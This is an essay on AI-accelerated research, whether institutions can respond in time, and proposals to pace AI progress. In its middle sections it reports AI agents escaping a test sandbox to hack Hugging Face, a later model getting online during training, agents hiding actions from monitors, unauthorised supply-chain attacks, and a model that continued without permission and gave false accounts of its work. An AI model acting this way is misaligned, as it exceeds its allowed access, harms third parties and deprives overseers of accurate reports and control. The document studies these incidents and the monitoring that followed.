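The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside organization that Anthropic allowed to work with its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

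The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements, computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI did by itself. METR's staff also held about fifteen interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

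According to thezvi, including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to about 1.9. thezvi also says that including them makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, as someone could argue from the released models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the unreleased models' code names and dates: Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

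That last number is METR's central result. It is the ratio of two slopes on a graph of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Since then it has risen at about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15.

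The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the slopes. Considering everything they had seen, most METR staff still thought the pace had about doubled, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate also varies with the method used.

One such choice is how to fit the trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. On this reading, part of the gain was a one-time jump, perhaps because Mythos was a larger model, and a smaller part was a lasting increase in pace. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

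Anthropic may also have been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. If the earlier slope had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent slope would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that much of the acceleration visible from outside came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy what others have shown to be possible, but only until it catches up. So the field as a whole has probably sped up less than Anthropic.

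Finally, the index consists of well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might be slower. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers train models heavily on well-specified tasks, so the gains are real for coding and mathematics but a poor guide to progress on everything else.

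### How much of the gain came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and stresses how uncertain this share is. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part at the start, in late 2025.

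The 80 per cent is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, or 0.72. On this estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by roughly 1.6.

Thezvi thinks METR's result puts reality several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That is roughly right if one counts the whole acceleration, because doubling overall progress with the same computing power requires algorithmic progress to triple in pace, which OpenBrain achieves in January 2027. If one counts only the part that METR attributes to AI, algorithmic progress is about twice as fast, which is roughly on schedule. Either way, the forecast did much better than most people expected in 2025. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and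 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The public report omits most of the basis for METR's 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which of its conclusions depended on it. The remaining evidence is mainly the graph, the staff's reports of large gains, and the finding about training. Interviews and polls were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR treated the informal Slack polls behind the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

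Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is "hard to say exactly". He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

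McCandlish's reason is serious if the speed-up is dangerous, since a method that doubles one company's speed would be very valuable to its competitors. But keeping the evidence hidden leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement, and METR reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A company in that position might want investors to hear that it is speeding up, although Anthropic's August report had, if anything, made the speed-up sound smaller.

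New methods invented by people could also explain the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers found that technique before AI was doing much of their research.

Money is another possible cause of the acceleration. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. More revenue lets a company hire more people and buy more chips. Naam's November essay summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Karthik Tadepalli has made a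 similar argument about computing power used for research.

METR's finding about training does not settle this, because experiments can take far more computing power than training a finished model. A company could keep the growth of its training runs steady and still give its researchers far more chips for experiments. The extra experiments would lead to better algorithms, and METR's graph would look the same as if AI had produced them.

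These explanations overlap and can both be true, because much of the spending is on AI. At OpenAI the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. If Anthropic's researchers work in a similar way, an economist would count their AI use as an input whose cost is rising, and METR would count its effects as AI doing research.

The case that AI speeds up research is therefore fairly strong, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. Rising benchmark scores, the judgement of outside investigators with unusual access, and the thousands of dollars a day that some researchers spend on the tools all support it. The size of the effect is much less certain, but even if AI were responsible for only half of the extra speed, it would be multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.3.

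### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

METR's graph bends once, in October 2025, which shows that the pace changed but gives little information about whether it will change again. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points on this index, so a steady slope already means exponential growth in efficiency. Self-sustaining acceleration would appear as a slope that kept getting steeper with the same number of people and chips. Anthropic's slope has become steeper once, during a year when the company grew enormously.

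METR still considered further acceleration a significant risk. It saw no evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But it was not confident about these bottlenecks, because its view of them had changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Because Anthropic's supply of chips and money is growing, the finding also doesn't show that progress would continue, let alone accelerate, if that growth stopped.

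Naam argues that the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself. In his September essay, published before METR's report, he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger, which puts k, the multiplication factor from Fermi's pile, at 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement from outside the loop would then lead to further improvements worth only 11 to 25 per cent of the original in total. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from the same month put k at about 0.6, much closer to the threshold of 1, which would make the further improvements worth 150 per cent of the original.

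Both estimates put AI below the threshold, but they differ greatly on how far below. METR's report gives some reason to raise Naam's figure, since AI appears to be contributing more at Anthropic than public data had suggested. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

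In November, after METR's report, Naam added new data from inside the companies. He calculated that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

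Much of this contrast depends on the choice of an 80 per cent success rate. In the same OpenAI data, agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and succeeded almost three times as often as in March on tasks of four to eight hours. If unclear instructions or broken tools make an agent fail one short task in five, its horizon at 80 per cent will be very short however good it becomes at long tasks. Naam adjusted for such problems in OpenAI's data and says his overall conclusions hardly change, but the adjustment is uncertain.

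Naam's figures are also compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by working alone. An assistant that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can spot its failures quickly. His figures are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that AI has sped up research. They are much better evidence against the claim that AI can soon take over research completely, because a system working alone for months would have to complete thousands of short tasks with no one to correct it. If it succeeded at each task 80 per cent of the time and could not recover from a mistake, it would complete ten in a row only about 11 per cent of the time.

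Current AI systems seem to be bad at recovering from mistakes in research. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to a conference but not yet published. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and interpret the results, and the papers' authors then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not take in feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio concludes that better scores on checkable tasks do not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

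The agents in that experiment were from the summer of 2026, and later systems might do better. METR included similar work in its next round of tests on public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

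Designing a test is representative of the work a self-improving system would have to do, because the system can't tell whether a change has made it better without a good way to measure improvement. If people have to keep supplying the tests, they will limit the speed of self-improvement however fast AI writes the code. Reed raised the same difficulty about automated researchers who cannot see how well their systems do at real jobs. AI's weakness at designing tests may not last, since companies badly need this skill and will try hard to train it.

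Forecasts based on these data differ by years. Todd extended Anthropic's own figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, thinks AI is a couple of months away from matching the best people at AI research. Such forecasts assume that AI will take on the remaining parts of AI research about as fast as it took on the earlier ones, which were mostly parts that a computer could check.

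A company could test the feedback directly by holding some teams' staff and computing power fixed for several months while giving them each new model as it arrived. If those teams kept speeding up, it would be strong evidence that the gains produce further gains. If they sped up once and then levelled off, it would favour Naam's view. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have records that approximate this experiment, since some teams gain chips or people much faster than others. Outsiders can't run the experiment, and even the acceleration that METR found would have been hard to detect from the models Anthropic had released.

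## Whether institutions can keep up, 2025 and 2026

Faster AI research threatens trial and error only if the people who correct mistakes do not speed up too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research group Forethought, argue that most of these people won't. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people think and institutions act at close to their present speed.

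### A century in a decade

The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This hardly matters while AI's share is tiny. But if AI did 1 per cent as much thinking as people, and that amount multiplied by 20 every year, it would do a fifth as much as people after one year and four times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up when AI passes people, with the largest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science and smaller ones in drug development, where experiments are slow.

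*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replays the years since 1925 at ten times their real speed to show what such a decade would be like. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

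The danger of faster technological progress comes from the things that don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare uneven acceleration to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why it met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

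The vaccine example also shows that institutions can hurry, since drug approval normally takes much longer than a month. But the agency was giving one problem nearly all its attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many problems in quick succession, including new weapons, AI that helps autocrats hold power, and disputes over the rights of digital minds. Emergency procedures would then be much less useful, because institutions could not give each problem that much attention.

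They claim that people would need to prepare for fast progress, not that it would be worse than slow progress. AI advisers could help, though some of the problems would probably arrive before good advisers did. Their forecast also depends on AI replacing researchers, whereas at present AI mostly assists them. If technology as a whole advanced at twice its normal pace, which is about the speed-up that METR estimated for AI progress at Anthropic, the equivalent in the same comparison would be people awake for eight hours and twenty minutes a day. That would be a handicap, but people could still govern themselves.

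### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that faster research doesn't have to mean faster harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and firms start using those products. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so the pace of adoption would limit its effects even if research became arbitrarily fast. They expect the transformation to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

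Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already recognized the sepsis.

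AI can improve much more slowly in the real world than in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless companies lose out in the market. Cruise put its driverless cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo did, then lost its licence and fell behind.

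If they are right, society has about as long to adapt to AI as it had with earlier inventions, and premise 3 of the argument from speed fails. They list steamboats among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them, although effective steamboat regulation took decades.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis tools, doctors started consulting chatbots on their own. One survey found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year.

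Surveys like these count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

Its better point is that the *AI 2027* scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so most of the economy could adopt AI slowly without changing the outcome. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they can use a new model for research at once. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out one of the three groups.

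The evidence from 2026 suggests each side is right about a different group. The wider economy looked normal. In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of jobs, though he disagrees with them about safety. GDP growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI was overtaking people at nearly every mental task but the world remained "much the same".

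AI companies adopted AI extremely quickly, and their systems were already doing much of the work on the next ones. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not slow this loop, though it does limit the damage a faulty system can do there.

Slow adoption doesn't hold back criminals either, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the follow-up. Their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but an attacker can cause harm without reorganising a company first, so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They favour resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, over restricting AI. Programs that search software for flaws far better than any unaided person have been free to download for years, and defenders came to rely on them. They also argue that restrictions would delay attackers only briefly, because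 models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

This is a good case for resilience, but resilience requires legislatures to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools and hospitals to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Their alternative to slowing AI therefore depends on the institutions whose speed MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt.

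Slow adoption also doesn't settle what kind of technology AI is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. People may use the time a slow start gives them to prepare for the wrong problem.

### What a slow response costs

Suppose AI capability doubles every T months and people take L months to respond to a problem. By the time they respond, capability has multiplied by 2^(L/T).

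One measure of the speed of AI progress is how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a human. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time closer to four months.

| Response lag | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
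| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 10.8 times | 64 times |

A legislature might start work on a rule when AI can do three-hour tasks and finish two years later. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it would grow 10.8 times in that period, and the rule would apply to systems that can do 32-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the systems could do 192-hour tasks, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. To keep the growth at 10.8 times at the faster rate, the legislature would have to finish in about 14 months instead of 24.

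A system that can do tasks 64 times as long won't necessarily do 64 times as much harm. METR's tasks are mostly well specified, and nobody is trying to stop the AI from completing them. Real harm depends on who has the system, what they want and how well the target is defended, and the defenders can use AI too. Some crimes also need only a certain level of ability. If stealing from a bank takes a skilled hacker thirty hours, the ability to do three-hundred-hour tasks adds little.

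Harm might stay close to zero for years and then rise sharply when AI can complete some whole chain of steps. In that case, the number of doublings during the lag before institutions respond gives a rough idea of the chance that the rise comes first. A two-year lag contains about three and a half doublings at the slower rate and six at the faster one, so the faster rate creates more opportunities to cross a dangerous threshold.

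The harm from delay also depends on the rule. A safety test designed for three-hour tasks will probably be useless for five-week ones, but a duty to report incidents works about as well for both. Slow institutions would therefore do better to start with rules that don't depend on how capable the AI is.

### The Hugging Face attack and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The response to the break-in is the best test so far of how quickly people can correct a serious failure by advanced AI.

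OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a model still in development could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by design. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, the agents found flaws in OpenAI's own systems and used them to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face because they judged its servers might hold data that would help with the tasks. They gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

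| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new safeguards | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack | 46 |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra | 54 |
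| 20 September | Another OpenAI model gets online during training | 71 |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 79 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models | 82 |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research report further weaknesses | 103 |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August measures. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its research systems more strictly and extended monitoring to more of its models' activity. Classifiers now checked every token, the small unit of text a model processes, and passed suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff were expected to pause the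 activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

These measures also delayed OpenAI's research. The company said in a statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Nvidia meanwhile brought together more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to develop security standards for AI agents.

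So far this looks like successful trial and error. The attack did limited damage, the victim noticed it within days, and OpenAI changed its practices in 38 days. Even if capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about a quarter in that time. The attack also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risk comes mainly from deployment, because it began in a company's internal test and involved a model that no customer had used.

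### The second escape

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied, the alert came in half the time allowed and the human response took about five times the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of gap between machine and human speed.

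OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. A company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* says the agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The agents used these to break out of their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

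One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression program that much of the web relies on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), somebody had fixed the underlying fault in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but the project released a new version only after OpenAI reported the problem. AI found the danger quickly, but the fix had gone unreleased for months, and everyone who uses Brotli still has to install the new version.

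The Straits Times also reports that, in a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

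It is also unclear whether fixing one failure prevents similar ones. OpenAI turned the July attack into a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than its predecessors to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people will install). In September, The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

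OpenAI's testers found that GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, sometimes continued without permission and gave false accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Customers want a persistent agent, but such an agent is also more likely to look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI cancelled the October release, which shows that a company can catch such problems before they reach the public.

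Engineers could apply what they learned from one burst steamboat boiler to the next, because steam and iron behaved the same way in both. Developers train each new AI model to be more capable, and it may fail in ways the previous one didn't. If so, quick repairs after each incident may not make AI steadily safer, even though they did make steamboats safer.

### Weeks for a company, years for a law

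Everything OpenAI did in those weeks was voluntary, and its rivals did not have to do the same. Laws apply to all companies but take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. December 2027 is 80 months after the proposal, while OpenAI made its announcement 38 days after the attack.

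The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU. It had to agree on rules for 27 countries, and it began before any major disaster, so part of those 80 months was preparation rather than delay in responding. But the high-risk duties mainly cover products in use, so they would probably not have prevented the July attack even if they had been in force.

Steamboat mechanics also responded faster than Congress, but their customers could see which boats blew up. Most AI incidents happen inside companies. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases caused no known harm in the real world. Other companies and regulators can learn from these mistakes only if the two companies share what they find.

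### Proposals to buy time

If institutions can't respond much faster, another option is to slow the progress of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to a summary by the news agency ANI, he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

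Many people also signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter. One of them, Dean Ball, said in a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". That makes sense if they expect progress to become far faster than it is now. They want a speed limit that will matter later, whereas a pause would stop progress now. Another commenter liked the idea of a speed limit but didn't know how anyone would measure or enforce it.

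Later that month, a group that included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on AI that automates its own development. They warned that a year of advances could happen in weeks. Olson reports that they considered this far from certain, since limited computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. They asked for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and a way for governments to see how much AI research is automated. They also wanted companies and governments to plan in advance how to pause certain kinds of work, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

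The last request addresses response lag most directly. Much of the time between a warning and a correction is spent deciding who has the authority to act and what they should do. If people settle this in advance, they can respond in days when it would otherwise take a year. OpenAI's 30-minute rule was a small attempt to do this, and the September evidence suggests that such rules need practice before they work.

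### Noah Smith's objection

In November, Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that pacing would achieve little. If AI can start an intelligence explosion at some level of capability, halving the pace would only delay reaching that level from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing the explosion would require a complete halt, and Smith agrees with Vinge that competition makes a halt impossible. He does think frightened governments could manage a slowdown. He also expects that safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began, and that the superintelligent AI would choose its own values.

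Smith is right that a slowdown wouldn't stop AI from approaching a threshold, but it would reduce how much capability grows while institutions respond to each problem. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 8-fold rather than 64-fold during a two-year lag. This would help with every problem on the way to the threshold, including those that would give people a reason to stop before reaching it.

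A few years could also affect the explosion itself. Even if superintelligent AI eventually takes over safety research, people will have trained the system that starts the process, and Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that this system's preferences could largely determine what follows. In 11 days, OpenAI found and closed several ways for its models to escape. Two to five years of similar work might not be enough, but it would probably make some difference. The pace Ball describes would also limit the explosion, as would the minimum time between generations of AI that Ord suggests. Smith's calculation doesn't apply to such a limit, though his doubts about competition do.

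A stronger objection to pacing is that people may not use the extra time. Governments often act only after a disaster, and if they would do so here, a slowdown would delay their response as well as the danger. Companies could also spend the time making their current systems more profitable. The case for pacing therefore depends on what governments and companies promise to do with the time.

Smith also argues that steady progress may be just as disruptive as an explosion. In about three years, AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had solved, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He points out that a technology often has little effect on an industry until it becomes useful enough to be worth buying. Productivity then rises very quickly before levelling off. He cites studies that found this pattern with electric power and computer-controlled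 machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use electricity as an example, but emphasise that it took forty years to affect the whole economy. Both accounts can be true if individual factories changed quickly but at different times. National statistics would then show gradual change, while the people responsible for one industry had only a few years to adapt. AI could overwhelm a labour ministry or a medical regulator in the same way, even without an explosion in its capabilities.

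Smith's objection to pacing is mainly about an intelligence explosion. He concedes that a slowdown might help safety research keep up if progress is steady. If he is right that steady progress could be just as disruptive, that scenario deserves as much attention as an explosion, and the possibility that pacing would help there weakens his case against pacing.

### Learning from released systems

Another response to fast progress is to release AI gradually. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and write rules. This is Wildavsky's case for trial and error again. On this view, it is dangerous for a company to keep its systems secret until they are perfect, because society would then have no experience with weaker AI when a very powerful one arrives.

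The record of predictions supports this. In a guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers did not foresee how many people would adopt chatbots as companions, or that flattering chatbots would encourage some users' delusions. Many did predict that AI would soon manipulate elections, but this had not happened by 2025. Nobody could have written good rules for companion chatbots before people used them. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before paying customers, so some problems could come to light while few people had access.

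But people learn only about the systems they can use. An unreleased model took part in the July attack, and another got online in September. A cautious company can make this problem worse if it holds back releases but keeps training, because the systems the public can use then fall further behind those the company is using to build the next ones. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models three days after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

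Outside evaluators could close part of this gap without a release. METR and Redwood Research learned about weaknesses at OpenAI that no customer could have found, and Amodei's proposal would place evaluators inside the companies permanently. For now, evaluators need the companies' permission to work, and the companies can limit what evaluators tell the public, as Anthropic did with METR's report.
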